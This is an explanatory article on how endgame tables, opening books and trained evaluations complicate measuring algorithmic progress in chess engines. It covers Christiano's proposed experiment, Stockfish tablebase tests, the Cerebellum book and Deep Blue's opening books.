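# Separating precomputed knowledge from algorithmic gains when measuring chess engine progress

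## What is precomputed knowledge, and why does it complicate measuring engine progress?

A chess engine is a program that plays chess. In 1951 Alan Turing published the first one able to play a full game, and he worked out its moves with pencil and paper. In 1997 Deep Blue, a machine IBM built to play chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match at tournament speed. Stockfish, a free engine that volunteers maintain, now beats any human even on an old or cheap computer. Because the task has stayed the same and testers have rated the best programs since the 1980s, people often turn to chess, including some forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI), when they want to know how fast software improves apart from the computers it runs on.

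Precomputed knowledge is anything an engine uses in play that a computer worked out beforehand. In a modern engine, it includes tables of solved endings, stored opening moves and, in most cases, an evaluation function whose numbers were set by training. Some of it took more computing than the makers of a 1990s engine could have bought. When a new engine with these resources beats an old one, the margin reflects both better programming ideas and decades of cheaper processors, and the score alone does not separate the two.

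### The parts of an engine

The core of an engine is its search. From the current position, the program generates its legal moves, then the opponent's replies, then its own answers to those, building a tree that soon contains millions of positions. It cannot follow the tree to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and applies the evaluation, a function that scores a position without looking further ahead, often in hundredths of a pawn. The program carries these scores back up the tree, taking the highest on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's, and plays the move with the highest score. Much of the work in designing a search is finding ways to skip branches that cannot change the choice, so that the engine finds the same move after examining fewer positions.

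For decades, programmers mostly wrote the evaluation by hand, with a bonus for a safe king, a penalty for a weak pawn, and so on. In a learned evaluation, a training procedure sets the numbers. Stockfish has used a learned evaluation since version 12, in 2020. It is a small neural network of a type called NNUE, which runs fast on ordinary processors.

Many engines use two kinds of precomputed knowledge. An opening book stores early positions and the moves to play in them. An endgame table, also called a tablebase, gives the exact result of every position with up to a set number of pieces.

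The second game of Deep Blue's 1997 match with Kasparov shows how little searching an engine can need early in a game. Deep Blue chose 17 of its first 19 moves with almost no computation during the game. The first nine, a standard opening called the Ruy Lopez, came straight from its opening book. The next eight came from what its designers called the extended book, a statistical summary of 700,000 grandmaster games. When the summary favoured one move strongly enough, Deep Blue played it without searching. On moves 18 and 19 it did search, and could examine about 200 million positions a second, but the summary still added a small bonus to the grandmasters' choice, worth 17 hundredths of a pawn on one move and 9 hundredths on the other. Kasparov then played a move that took the game out of the database, and after that Deep Blue had to rely on its search and evaluation.

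If a game lasts long enough, the engine can look up the result of a position in an endgame table. A program builds the table by working backwards from checkmate. It marks every checkmate, then every position from which a player can force one on the next move, and continues until it finds no new wins. The remaining positions are draws. By 2005 programmers had completed the tables for all positions with up to six pieces, counting the two kings. The table can also help earlier in the game, because a search that starts with ten pieces may reach positions in the table through captures, and there the engine gets an exact result instead of an estimate.

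### Strength, computing and progress

Chess players and engine testers measure strength in Elo, a rating scale on which the difference between two players predicts the score between them. If one player's rating is *d* points higher, that player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a win counting as one point and a draw as half. For a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 gives 0.76, or 76 points from 100 games. The handbook of FIDE, the international chess federation, gives the formula as a close approximation to its official table. Only differences carry meaning. Adding 500 points to everyone on a list changes no prediction, and a rating from one list does not transfer to another whose members never play each other.

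A long series of chess ratings usually reflects hardware progress as well as software progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list from 1984 to 2018 and finds a fairly regular climb, with one notable jump in 2008, when the association moved some programs from a 1,200 MHz machine with 256 MB of memory to a 2.4 GHz machine with 2 GB. A new version of Rybka, then a leading engine, took first place at the same time. Katja Grace, whose earlier analysis AI Impacts quotes, found large jumps on other lists that had kept their hardware. The Swedish jump exceeded those by roughly 120 points, about what the average program on the Swedish list gained in the changeover. Both hardware and software therefore contributed to the jump, and separating their effects required a comparison with other lists.

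A cleaner definition of algorithmic progress is that a program needs less computation to play at the same level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the same idea to AI models, calling one model more efficient than another if it reaches the same performance with less computation in training or in use. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress this way and also as the rise in capability at a fixed training budget. Engine developers report both kinds of figure. The Stockfish team estimated that version 17 could analyse games at least six times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality, and reported that version 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44 Elo over version 18.

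These figures describe playing compute, the computation an engine does during the game. They leave out preparation compute, the computation done beforehand to make tables, books, tuned constants and trained weights. Users who download the engine don't have to repeat that work. Current engines use large amounts of both kinds of compute. According to the Stockfish team's notes on version 18, from January 2026, the engine can search more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. The team also reports there that it trained the engine's networks on over 100 billion positions with evaluations from Leela Chess Zero, a separate engine that uses larger neural networks. For version 19, the training set grew to hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored with a strong Leela network.

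Training compute and playing compute can substitute for each other, so counting only one gives a misleading measure of progress. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes with AlphaZero, a method that learns entirely from self-play, and then had saved versions play with searches of between 1 and 512 positions per move. On the 9×9 board, ten times more training compute replaced about fifteen times as much playing compute, until the search had shrunk to a single position. Someone who counted only playing compute would therefore conclude that the more heavily trained program was about fifteen times more efficient, although both programs came from the same method.

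Jones had expected that gaining strength through training would take more compute than gaining it through search during play, and on reflection explained that a search has to do well in only one position, while training has to cover every position the program may meet. The exchange rate between the two was measured in Hex on a small board, so the figure of fifteen should not be applied to chess, but the accounting problem is the same in both games.

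Suppose engines A and B have identical search and evaluation and run on identical processors, but B also has an endgame table that took one such processor a year to compute. B thinks for 60 minutes a game, and A needs 75 minutes to score 50 percent against it. B is therefore 1.25 times as efficient if we count only the computing done during play. Over a match of 1,000 games, however, A uses 1,250 hours of computing, while B uses 1,000 hours during play plus 8,760 for the table, nearly eight times A's total. Because the table saves 15 minutes a game, B's total computing falls below A's only after about 35,000 games.

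The year of computation behind A's table doesn't matter to someone who just wants the stronger engine, because that work is already done. It matters a great deal to someone asking how much better programmers have become at writing engines. If A's developers had worked 25 years earlier, on processors a thousand times slower, the table would have taken them a thousand years to build. Their engine would have lacked it because of slow hardware, even if they understood perfectly well how to build it. But if a later programmer found a way to build the same table with a thousandth of the work, that would be a real algorithmic gain, because A's developers could have used the method to build the table in a year on those slower processors.

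### Christiano's proposal

In July 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked for an experiment that would address this problem, among others. His post, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, grew out of a discussion with Carl Shulman, another researcher on the future of AI, and offered prizes of $1,000 to $10,000 for running the experiment. Christiano wanted to know how easy it is to improve software, because this would affect how fast AI advances once AI systems do much of the research. He chose chess for its long history and its clear, consistent measure of performance, though he granted that it was not the most relevant domain, and some commenters doubted that it was relevant at all.

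Christiano attributes progress in engines to better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. Programmers write engines for the machines of their day, and a design that suits a large machine may be of little use on a small one. Commenters on his post gave two examples. Modern engines keep a very large table in memory of positions they have already examined, whereas old engines had little memory available. Stockfish also makes good use of many processor cores at once, which most engines from before about 1996 did badly or not at all. An old engine on a modern machine is therefore at a disadvantage unrelated to how well it played on the hardware it was written for.

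To separate adaptation from plain improvement, he proposed two matches between an old engine and a new one, each close to the best of its time:

- Run the old engine on the hardware of its own day, and find how little compute the new engine needs to beat it.
- Run the new engine on modern hardware, and find how much compute the old engine needs to beat it.

He illustrated the possible results with made-up numbers. In the first match, the new engine might win with 1 percent of the old hardware, a hundredfold improvement on the task the old programmers had set themselves. In the second, the old engine might need 10,000 times the new hardware. This figure combines improvement with adaptation, so adaptation would account for the remaining factor of 100. Ordinary estimates of software progress would fall somewhere between the two results, depending on the tester's hardware. The first match could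 also understate progress, since few people still try to write the best possible engine for a 1995 computer.

Later work on language models found the same dependence on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes the advantage of a new training method over an old one as a function *f*(*C*), where the new method with compute *C*/*f*(*C*) matches the old method with compute *C*. In its comparison, the transformer, the network design behind current language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at a lenient performance target and 29 times as efficient at a stricter one. In this notation, Christiano's first match measures *f* at the compute of the old machine, and his second measures it at the far larger amount that an old engine needs to keep up with a modern one.

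Christiano suggested Fritz, the commercial engine that won the 1995 world computer championship, as the old engine, and the Stockfish version that won Season 20 of the Top Chess Engine Championship as the new one. For the match on old hardware, he would accept whichever modern engine played best on a tiny computer, provided it used no more memory than the old machine had. He also wanted comparable thinking times for both sides and a third engine to check the head-to-head results. Counting operations across such different machines would be awkward, but he hoped that using only consumer processors would limit the uncertainty to about a factor of two.

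Precomputed knowledge most directly threatens the first match, which is meant to isolate software gains by holding the new engine to the old machine's compute. Modern tables and trained weights contain the results of computation that the old machine could never have done. Christiano wanted to exclude endgame tables, opening books and learned heuristics if making them took more compute than "would have been affordable for the old engine", or at least to estimate their influence where exclusion proved impossible. He expected this rule to seriously limit which new engines anyone could use.

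Christiano's reason was that including these resources "could significantly overstate the returns of human R&D". If engines became 100 times as efficient over some period, and a factor of 10 came from tables and weights that only cheap modern computing made possible, then the programmers' own work contributed the other factor of 10. A forecaster who credited the programmers with the full factor of 100 would overestimate what ten times as many researchers could achieve without more computers. He wanted a separate number for the precomputed part, which he did not consider unimportant.

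The test is rough because excluding a resource also excludes the human idea behind it. NNUE had to be invented, and a 1995 team that knew of the idea might have gained something by training a much smaller network on its own budget. A yes-or-no rule gives no credit for that smaller network. The result also depends on the opponent, because a table that was impractical for a team in 1977 may have been practical twenty years later.

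In the comments, Christiano leaned towards a simpler and stricter version. He would "basically remove" the endgame tables and opening book from the match on old hardware, and he had in mind a Stockfish from before the introduction of NNUE, which he dated to August 2020. One commenter used the game of Go to show how much the treatment of learned evaluations can affect the result. KataGo, a neural-network engine, reaches a strong amateur rank of 5 dan on a public server when it runs on a single processor core and examines one line of play per move. The commenter said that older Go engines cannot reach that rank even on large computing clusters. The improvement is enormous when measured by the compute used during play, and the commenter attributed most of it to hardware that had made neural networks practical.

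Endgame tables and opening books drew less discussion. Christiano listed tighter control of the tables among the things he would pay more for, and offered $100 to $1,000 for desk research that changed the design, for instance by working out how much the tables matter. Forum member hippke, whose experiments had already covered half of the proposal, replied that tables and books typically have a small influence and could reasonably be ignored in the experiment, but gave no figure.

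## How much strength do endgame tables add?

hippke did put a figure on the tables in another post from 2021, written in answer to Christiano's request. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke listed them among the minor influences and wrote that seven-piece tables seem to be worth about 50 Elo, but showed no test. The Stockfish project has run tests, mostly with six-piece tables, and they point to much less. The tables added about 15 Elo to the versions from before the engine had a neural network, and they add 1 to 3 Elo to recent ones.

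### Building a table backwards

Programmers call the method retrograde analysis. A small ending, king and rook against king, is enough to show all of it. There are 64 × 63 × 62 = 249,984 ways to place the three pieces, and twice as many positions once we count whose turn it is. The program discards the illegal ones and then labels the rest, with White holding the rook:

1. It marks every checkmate. In one of them the white king stands on b6, the rook on c8 and the black king on a8.
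2. It takes back White's last move. With the rook on c1 and White to play, the rook can go to c8 and give that checkmate, so this position is a win in one move.
3. It looks for positions in which every legal move by Black leads to a win already marked. Suppose the white king is on b6, the rook on c1 and the black king on b8. The rook guards c8 and the white king guards a7, b7 and c7, so Black must go to a8, which is the position from step 2. Black is lost.
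4. It takes back White's move again. With the white king on b5, White can step to b6 and reach the position from step 3, so this is a win in two.

The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until a pass marks no new positions. Any position still unmarked is a draw, usually because Black can take the rook. The longest win in this ending takes 16 moves.

Proving that Black is lost takes more checking than proving that White can win, because every Black move must fail, while White needs only one good move. Ronald de Man, who wrote the generator for the widely used Syzygy tables, explained in the 2026 forum thread *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* how his newest program finds losses. It works backward from the most recently found wins to collect candidate losses, then checks every reply in each candidate, including captures.

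Larger endings depend on smaller ones, because a capture leads to a table with fewer pieces. An ending with pawns also depends on others of the same size, because promotion turns a pawn into another piece without changing the number of pieces. The tables without pawns therefore have to be built first, then those with one pawn, and so on. According to *Op1*, a February 2026 announcement from the free chess server Lichess, the ending of rook and three pawns against rook and pawn depends on 175 other eight-piece endings.

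### How an engine uses the tables

A Syzygy set has two files for each combination of pieces. One stores only whether a position is won, drawn or lost, and the engine reads it during the search whenever a line of play reaches a position with few enough pieces.

The other file stores the distance to the next winning capture or pawn move. A player may claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so an engine that made no progress in a won position could end up with a draw. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, a 2018 Lichess post by revoof, describes this file as optional but necessary for converting complicated endings reliably. Once the game itself reaches a position in the tables, Stockfish discards every move that would give away the win or the draw and searches only the others, according to *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of its documentation.

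### What the tables cost to make

Each extra piece makes the set of tables more than 100 times larger. *8man Endgame Tablebases ELO gain?* (Daniel Inführ, 2021) lists the sizes for five, six and seven pieces, and the eight-piece figures come from Lichess and de Man.

| Pieces | Size of the set | Work to make it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 939 MiB | |
| Up to 6 | 149.2 GiB | About 5 days on a six-core PC (2013) |
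| Up to 7 | 16.7 TiB (18.4 TB) | 5 months on two machines (2018) |
| 8, partial | 63 TiB | |
| 8, complete | 1.5 to 2 PB (estimate) | Many decades on one PC (estimate) |

Generating the six-piece set took at least 32 GB of memory, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Bojun Guo, one of the main donors of computing power for Stockfish's tests, computed the seven-piece set with de Man's generator. One of Guo's two machines had 384 processor threads and more than 1 TB of memory. Forum members in *BIG NEWS! The 7 man syzygy tablebase files are complete* (2018) guessed that this machine had cost $70,000 to $100,000. If it ran for the whole five months, its 192 cores supplied about 700,000 core-hours, roughly a thousand times the 720 that the six-piece set took.

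Nobody has a complete set of eight-piece tables, and Lichess does not expect one soon. There are about 3.8 × 10^16 legal positions with eight pieces, nearly 100 times as many as with seven. In February 2026, Lichess put online a subset that Marc Bourzutschky computed. It covers positions in which a white and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Because neither pawn can promote until a capture happens, Bourzutschky could compute these positions without the rest of the eight-piece tables. The subset holds 1.3 percent of the legal eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece endings that occur in practical games, because the starting position has eight such pairs of pawns and at least one often survives.

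De Man's program could in principle generate the complete set on ordinary hardware. By the end of May 2026 he had used it to generate two of the 2,520 tables, including four knights against two rooks, which took 5 hours and 40 minutes. The largest tables are about 48 times as large. He expects the 792 tables with exactly one pawn to take about a month each, or 66 years on a single machine. Ender8pieces, another member of the thread, made a back-of-the-napkin estimate that finishing within a year would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The complete set would also require up to two petabytes of storage.

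Better programming has reduced the memory needed to generate endgame tables. In 2020, de Man estimated that eight-piece tables would need 64 TB of memory, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. His new generator needs 128 GB for the largest ones, 500 times less. It uses one bit per position and keeps compressed working files on disk. De Man says the method is very close to one that Urban Koistinen proposed in 2010.

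### Stockfish with and without tables

The best evidence comes from matches in which the same version of Stockfish plays itself, with tables on one side only. The project publishes the results on Stockfish's *Useful data* page. In the main series, the testers ran ten versions with six-piece tables, giving each side ten seconds for the game plus a tenth of a second per move (10+0.1). They held the tables in memory to make lookups fast. They started games from prepared positions in which White was already about a pawn better, because equal engines draw too often from level positions, and let every game run to its natural end.

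| Stockfish version | Evaluation | Gain from six-piece tables (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Hand-written | 14.5 ± 1.4 |
| 7 | Hand-written | 15.6 ± 1.3 |
| 8 | Hand-written | 15.8 ± 1.3 |
| 9 | Hand-written | 16.5 ± 1.5 |
| 10 | Hand-written | 16.2 ± 1.5 |
| 11 | Hand-written | 15.8 ± 1.5 |
| 12 | Neural network | 7.2 ± 1.4 |
| 13 | Neural network | 11.1 ± 1.4 |
| 14 | Neural network | 7.3 ± 1.4 |
| 15 | Neural network | 2.7 ± 1.4 |

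A gain of 16 Elo means scoring about 52.3 points out of 100 instead of 50. The 2.7 Elo gain for version 15 means scoring 50.4. By the project's rule of thumb, running the engine a little over 1 percent faster would add about as much at this time control.

The number of pieces matters. In a tournament between four copies of a development version of Stockfish 10, each playing more than 82,000 games, the copy with four-piece tables finished level with the copy that had none, both at −7 Elo relative to the field. Five-piece tables brought the rating to 2 and six-piece tables to 13. So the five-piece set was worth about 9 Elo and the sixth piece another 11. (Inführ's list credits the five-piece set with only 2 Elo, which seems to be its rating against the field and not its gain over having no tables.)

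With six times as much thinking time, 60+0.6, the gain from six-piece tables fell from 20 to 10.55 ± 2.25 Elo over 25,892 games. Kai Laskos, replying to Jouni (2020) in *Stockfish github has nice syzygy test*, found this odd because he expected stronger players to settle more of their games in the endgame. Part of the fall comes from draws, which rose from 59 to 71 percent, because the same advantage produces a smaller Elo difference when fewer games are decisive. Laskos doubted that draws explained all of it, and a rough calculation supports him. At the short time control, a gain of 20 Elo implies that the side with tables won about 57 percent of the decisive games. Had it kept that share, the extra draws would have cut the gain to about 14 Elo, but its share fell to 55 percent. The margins of error nearly cover the difference between 14 and 10.55 Elo, so the tables probably do add less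 strength at longer thinking times, but this is not certain.

For version 17.1, the project played 50,000 games at 10+0.1, with six-piece tables on a very fast solid-state drive. The side without tables won 13,671 games and lost 13,853. The estimated gain from tables is 1.26 ± 1.46 Elo, which is not distinguishable from zero. A gain above 3 Elo would be hard to reconcile with this result, at least for these openings and this time control.

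### Do seven pieces help more?

The evidence on seven-piece tables is thinner. In *7 piece tablebase gain for Stockfish*, forum member Jouni (2025) relayed a result from a September 2025 chat among developers, in which the side with tables gained 1.77 ± 1.53 Elo over 38,184 games at 60+0.6. Jouni said the test used seven-piece tables. Another member replied that it had used six-piece tables, and Jouni then quoted the question about seven-piece tables that had prompted the test. The published output doesn't give the piece count.

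Jouni's tables more likely covered seven pieces than six. Jouni wrote that the win-draw-loss files took up 8.5 TB of memory, far more than the entire six-piece set and about right for one half of the seven-piece set. But Jouni may have just looked up the size of the seven-piece files, in which case the figure is not independent evidence. The dispute makes little difference to the size of the effect. If the tables covered seven pieces, they added about as little strength to Stockfish as six-piece tables do. If they covered six, the result agrees with the test of version 17.1.

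In a 2021 thread, yurikvelo reported no Elo difference between Stockfish with part of the seven-piece set and Stockfish without tables, after runs of 1,000 and 500 games. The margin of error in runs that short is about 7 to 10 Elo, so they could not have settled how much strength the tables add.

Inführ suggested that the gains might grow sharply beyond seven pieces, because a table for all 32 pieces would play perfect chess. The premise is true, so the value of tables must rise steeply somewhere, but nothing measured so far suggests that this happens at seven or eight pieces. De Man gave a reason to doubt that it happens at eight in *Tablebase suggestion* (2026): the eight-piece positions that come up in games may tend to be either balanced enough to be easy draws or lopsided enough to be easy wins.

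The largest gain in any of these tests is about 20 Elo, in the round-robin with Stockfish 10. That is well below hippke's estimate of 50 Elo, and also below the 30 Elo that Inführ mentioned at one point in the forum discussion. hippke's matches between old and new engines used no tables, so the estimate did not distort those results. The estimate could still be closer to the truth for a weaker engine. The Stockfish series begins with version 6, which was already very strong, and a 1990s program with poor endgame play might gain more from the same tables.

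### Why so little?

Reading tables from a file can slow the engine down, because it takes time that the engine could spend searching. In *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test* (2025), Jouni described private tests in which tables did harm for perhaps the first 1,000 games, until the computer had copied the files into memory. Slow lookups cannot account for the results of the main series, however, because its tables were in memory from the start. Nor can they explain why the gain fell after version 11. De Man pointed out in the same thread that Stockfish's neural network takes much longer to evaluate a position than the old hand-written evaluation did, so a lookup now takes less time by comparison.

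Tables had only a small effect even in the main test series, which had no adjudication, where the testing program declares a result once both engines' scores look clear. In the 2021 discussion of eight-piece tables, yurikvelo argued that fast test games usually end by adjudication and that the decisive mistakes come earlier still, so the games may be over before the tables can matter. That is a fair objection to one test in the same thread, which used adjudication at a time control of 10+0.1 and measured −1.3 ± 3.7 Elo for tables over 4,000 games.

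In the version 17.1 test, 45 percent of the games were drawn, so lopsided openings had not mostly decided the games in advance, a possibility Jörg Oster had raised. The main series also used the same openings for every version, so the openings alone cannot explain the decline, although a stronger engine may convert a good opening into a win sooner.

More of the evidence fits a simpler explanation, that the search already plays most of these endings well enough. Four-piece tables, which cover the endings a search handles most easily, added nothing to Stockfish 10's strength. More thinking time also seems to reduce the gain. A forum member called Sesse described a typical case in which Stockfish is one or two pawns up in a drawn ending and shows a clear advantage, where the table would show a draw. The opposing engine holds the draw anyway, so correcting the evaluation doesn't change the result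 or add Elo.

This is also why tables can be very useful for analysis but nearly worthless in a match. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, analysts took about thirty years to establish that a single bishop move would have held the draw on move 66. Lichess's new tables confirm this with a lookup, but few engine games are decided by a position like that.

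The neural network probably accounts for much of the decline after version 11. The gain dropped from 15.8 to 7.2 Elo with version 12, the first to use NNUE, and the network is given as the cause in the project's notes. But it is not the whole explanation, because the gain rose again to 11.1 in version 13, which is more than the margins of error allow for, and each release changed the search as well as the network. One forum member said in the February 2026 discussion that the networks' training data included table results, so an engine may still benefit from the tables when it runs without the files.

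### The contrast with checkers

In checkers, the same technique added far more strength. Chinook, a program that Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta began in 1989, depended heavily on its endgame databases. Checkers starts with only 24 pieces and captures are mandatory, so the board empties fast. Chinook's search could therefore reach positions in the databases, where the result was known exactly, during the middlegame.

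The databases later made it possible to solve checkers. In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Schaeffer and colleagues proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. They had computed the result of every position with up to ten pieces, about 39 trillion in all. A search from the opening then had to reach only a position in the databases rather than the end of the game, and it could skip most of the roughly 5 × 10^20 possible positions.

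The seven-piece chess tables hold about ten times as many positions as those checkers databases, but they apply only after 25 of the 32 pieces have been captured, compared with 14 captures in checkers. Removing the databases from Chinook would have severely weakened it, whereas removing the six-piece tables from Stockfish 17.1 lowers its score by about two points in a 1,000-game match.

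## How much do opening books and game databases add?

Opening books can add much more strength than endgame tables, but the gain varies too widely to give as a single figure. In tests from July 2016, the same book added about 90 Elo to Stockfish when games started two moves into the opening, and roughly nothing when they started eight moves in. A book helps only in games that reach its stored positions, and its recommendations are the judgements of a player or a program, whereas an endgame table stores exact results.

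### How a book is made

The simplest way to make an opening book is to have a strong player type in the moves. This takes a lot of human knowledge and almost no computation.

A program can also compile a book from a collection of games. It counts how often players chose each move in a position and how well they scored with it, and keeps the moves with good records. Processing the games takes little computation, but thousands of masters played them over many decades, so Christiano's affordability rule is hard to apply to these books. A team in 1995 could not have obtained the games of 2015 with any number of computers, yet those games aren't the work of engine programmers either.

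Compute becomes the main resource needed to prepare a book when an engine analyses its positions. The best-documented case is Cerebellum, a book by Thomas Zipproth. He released it in July 2016 as part of Brainfish, a copy of Stockfish that plays from the book whenever it can. According to Zipproth's *Faq*, Cerebellum then held about 4.4 million positions, mostly ones that come up often in games between engines or between people. An engine first scores each position separately. A second program then recalculates the scores so that each position's score agrees with that of the best position reachable from it.

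Suppose the engine scores move A at 0.30 pawns for White and move B at 0.20. The book also holds the positions after Black's replies, and analysis of those positions shows that Black's best replies leave White ahead by only 0.05 after A and 0.18 after B. The program replaces the original scores with these, and the book now recommends B. An engine applies the same minimax rule during a game, but here the rule covers millions of stored positions, so a discovery on move 15 can change the recommendation on move 3.

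In a forum thread called *Low impact of opening phase in engine play?*, Kai Laskos said that the analysis for the Cerebellum opening book took about 1,000 seconds per position. If that held for all 4.4 million positions, with one processor core on each, the book took about 1.2 million core-hours, compared with roughly 700,000 for the seven-piece endgame tables. Laskos mentioned the figure only in passing, so the total could easily be wrong by a factor of several, but a 1990s team plainly could not have produced a book on this scale.

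A program can revise its opening book after seeing how its games turn out. This needs preparation compute if the games are self-play, but almost none if the program learns from games it would have played anyway. In *The future of computer chess* (2025), forum member Thorsten Czub recalled that Colossus, an early program, could already add learned lines to its book. He argued that large and growing books had to wait for better storage than tape. He also described how Mephisto III, a chess computer with an 8-bit processor, improved its book without extra hardware. It stored positions instead of move sequences, so it recognised a known position whatever the move order.

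### Deep Blue's two books

Deep Blue's ordinary opening book was small, with about 4,000 positions. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin wrote most of it by hand, with help from three other grandmasters. The positions were chosen to suit the machine, and Deep Blue checked every one in overnight runs. Before each game, the team picked a repertoire to fit the state of the match and could make late corrections in a separate "override" book.

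The team could leave many openings thinly covered because it trusted the extended book, a summary of grandmaster games. For each of several million positions, a program rated the moves that grandmasters had played. It gave higher ratings to moves played often, recently, by strong players and with good results. An annotator's exclamation mark also raised a move's rating, while a question mark lowered it.

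Deep Blue turned these ratings into bonuses and penalties of up to half a pawn, which the search could override if it found a clearly better move than the grandmasters' preference. For example, if the queen's pawn opening had a bonus of a tenth of a pawn, Deep Blue chose it unless the search rated another move more than a tenth of a pawn better.

In the second game of the 1996 match against Kasparov, a configuration error left Deep Blue without its hand-written opening book, which created something close to an experiment. Using its search and the extended book, a summary of human games, Deep Blue still followed established theory up to move 13, when Kasparov played something new, and it came out of the opening with a respectable position. One game is too little to estimate an Elo gain, but it shows that the extended book could stand in for much of the hand-written one.

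The handmade book mattered more in the last game of the 1997 match, which began with the score tied. Kasparov chose the Caro-Kann defence, and his pawn advance on move 7 allowed White to sacrifice a knight. Deep Blue played the sacrifice from its book, and Kasparov resigned after move 19. Miguel Illescas, one of the grandmasters who worked on the book, said years later that the team had entered the move that morning. Masters already knew the sacrifice, and adding it took practically no computing. The designers wrote that none of their preparation aimed specifically at Kasparov came up in the match, so the sacrifice seems to have been general opening knowledge that happened to apply in this game.

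### One book, two results

Brainfish without its book is ordinary Stockfish, so comparing the two measures the book's effect more directly. In *SPCC*, a 2016 forum post, Stefan Pohl reported a gain of around 80 Elo. Pohl attributed it both to the book moves, each of which draws on analysis of positions many moves further on, and to the time the engine saves for later in the game.

Pohl expected a smaller gain from other openings, because Zipproth had fed Cerebellum the 500 opening positions that Pohl used for testing, along with games from Pohl's earlier tests of Stockfish. Pohl described this as a test "in a perfect world", meant to show the book's full potential.

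Another tester then used openings that Zipproth had not prepared for. Brainfish played 1,000 games against asmFish, a version of Stockfish rewritten to run faster, with 20 seconds per side plus 0.2 seconds per move. Brainfish won by 70 Elo when the games started two moves into the opening, but lost by 16 Elo when they started from eight-move openings taken from grandmaster games.

Some members of the forum thread *Brainfish, a new concept of a chess engine* thought the reversal reflected the quality of the two books. One argued that grandmaster openings were still far better than anything an engine could compute. Another thought the result showed that the two books were about equal. Zipproth gave the simpler explanation that, after eight moves of varied grandmaster play, most of the positions were not in Cerebellum.

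The results fit that explanation well. Pohl rated asmFish about 20 Elo above ordinary Stockfish because of its speed, so Brainfish should lose to it by about 20 Elo when its book is useless. With the long openings, it lost by 16. After correcting for speed, the book was worth about 90 Elo with the short openings and about 4 Elo with the long ones, and the second figure is well within the margin of error of zero. Both runs used the same engine, book and time control.

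By 2020 the usual figure for Cerebellum was lower. In *Value of a really good book* (2020), Dann Corbit cited a gain of about 35 Elo from Pohl's test page, and yurikvelo added that the figure was for very fast games.

An opening book can also transfer one engine's knowledge to another. In 2019, Pohl's *SPCC* described BrainFish-2, which looked for moves first in a version of the Cerebellum book calculated with Leela, a neural-network engine, and then in the version calculated with Stockfish. Stockfish did not have its own neural network until a year later. Disabling a modern engine's learned evaluation would therefore not remove all the effects of neural-network training if the engine kept such a book.

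### Books built to beat other books

The gains are much larger in tournaments where Sedat Canbaz gives different books to the same engine, or nearly the same one. In a 2016 event, played mostly with the engine Houdini 1.5a, the winning book finished 141 Elo above the entry with no book. *can stockfish with book beat leela without book?* (2019) cites a 111 Elo gap from a later event. In the 2020 thread, forum member Mehmet Karaman gave a figure of 137 Elo for a book called Don.

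Ron Langeveld objected in the 2019 thread that the top books in these events were narrow, aimed at Stockfish and "filled with killer lines", which are prepared sequences that lead a particular opponent into a losing position. He doubted that a good, broad book was worth anywhere near 100 Elo. Corbit, who had quoted the figure of 111, agreed because Stockfish dominated the contests.

A single line in an opening book can have a large effect on an engine's score. Suppose two engines are equal, and one gets a book with a line that the other enters in a fifth of their games and always loses. They still score 50 percent each in the remaining games. The engine with the book now scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, a lead of about 70 Elo. The book adds nothing against an opponent that avoids the line, or against the first opponent once its developer changes one move. An improvement to the search usually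 helps against everyone, so a rating from games against one set of opponents is a better measure of a search improvement than of a book.

Players on the Playchess server, where people enter engines with private books, faced this problem. A forum member called Ovyron wrote in the 2020 thread that private books regularly beat Cerebellum and that their owners had to work on them every day to keep up. Ovyron guessed that the best private books added about 237 Elo compared with using no book. No test supports that number, and it reflects competition between book makers as much as engine strength.

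Books can also weaken an engine by forcing it to play moves it might have rejected. In the 2019 tournament, a book named after the CCRL rating list finished 23 Elo below the entry with no book. In 2016, a book for Rybka finished 46 Elo below. An old book is especially risky for a strong new engine, whose own search may be better than the book's analysis.

In the most striking comparison in the 2020 thread, Karaman gave one copy of Stockfish a 2020 book, DonLite2, and another the book of Deep Fritz 10, the program that beat world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2006. The copy with the newer book scored 65.5 percent over 100 games, with 33 wins, 65 draws and 2 losses. That is a lead of about 110 Elo, give or take 40, between copies with the same search and evaluation. Karaman concluded that books had improved enormously in 14 years. But some of the gap may exist because the older book made Stockfish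 play worse than it would have with no book. Testing a third copy without a book would have shown how much.

### The AlphaZero matches

The best-known argument about a missing opening book followed DeepMind's announcement of AlphaZero in December 2017. AlphaZero had played 100 games against Stockfish 8, winning 28 and drawing the rest. Critics complained that Stockfish had no opening book, too little memory for its table of examined positions, and a fixed minute for every move, so it couldn't spend more time on difficult ones.

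In 2018, Silver and colleagues published a fuller set of matches in *Science*. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish and lost 6 in the main match, which used a much slower time control. Silver and colleagues also ran matches from common human openings and from the positions used in the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship, and another in which Stockfish had a strong opening book. AlphaZero won all of these matches as well.

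So the missing book did not decide the outcome. The main match also roughly limits how much a book could have been worth. AlphaZero's score of 57.45 percent is a lead of about 52 Elo, so a book that gained Stockfish 70 or 90 Elo, as Cerebellum did in the fast tests of 2016, would have reversed the result under the same conditions. The book was probably worth less than that against AlphaZero at this speed.

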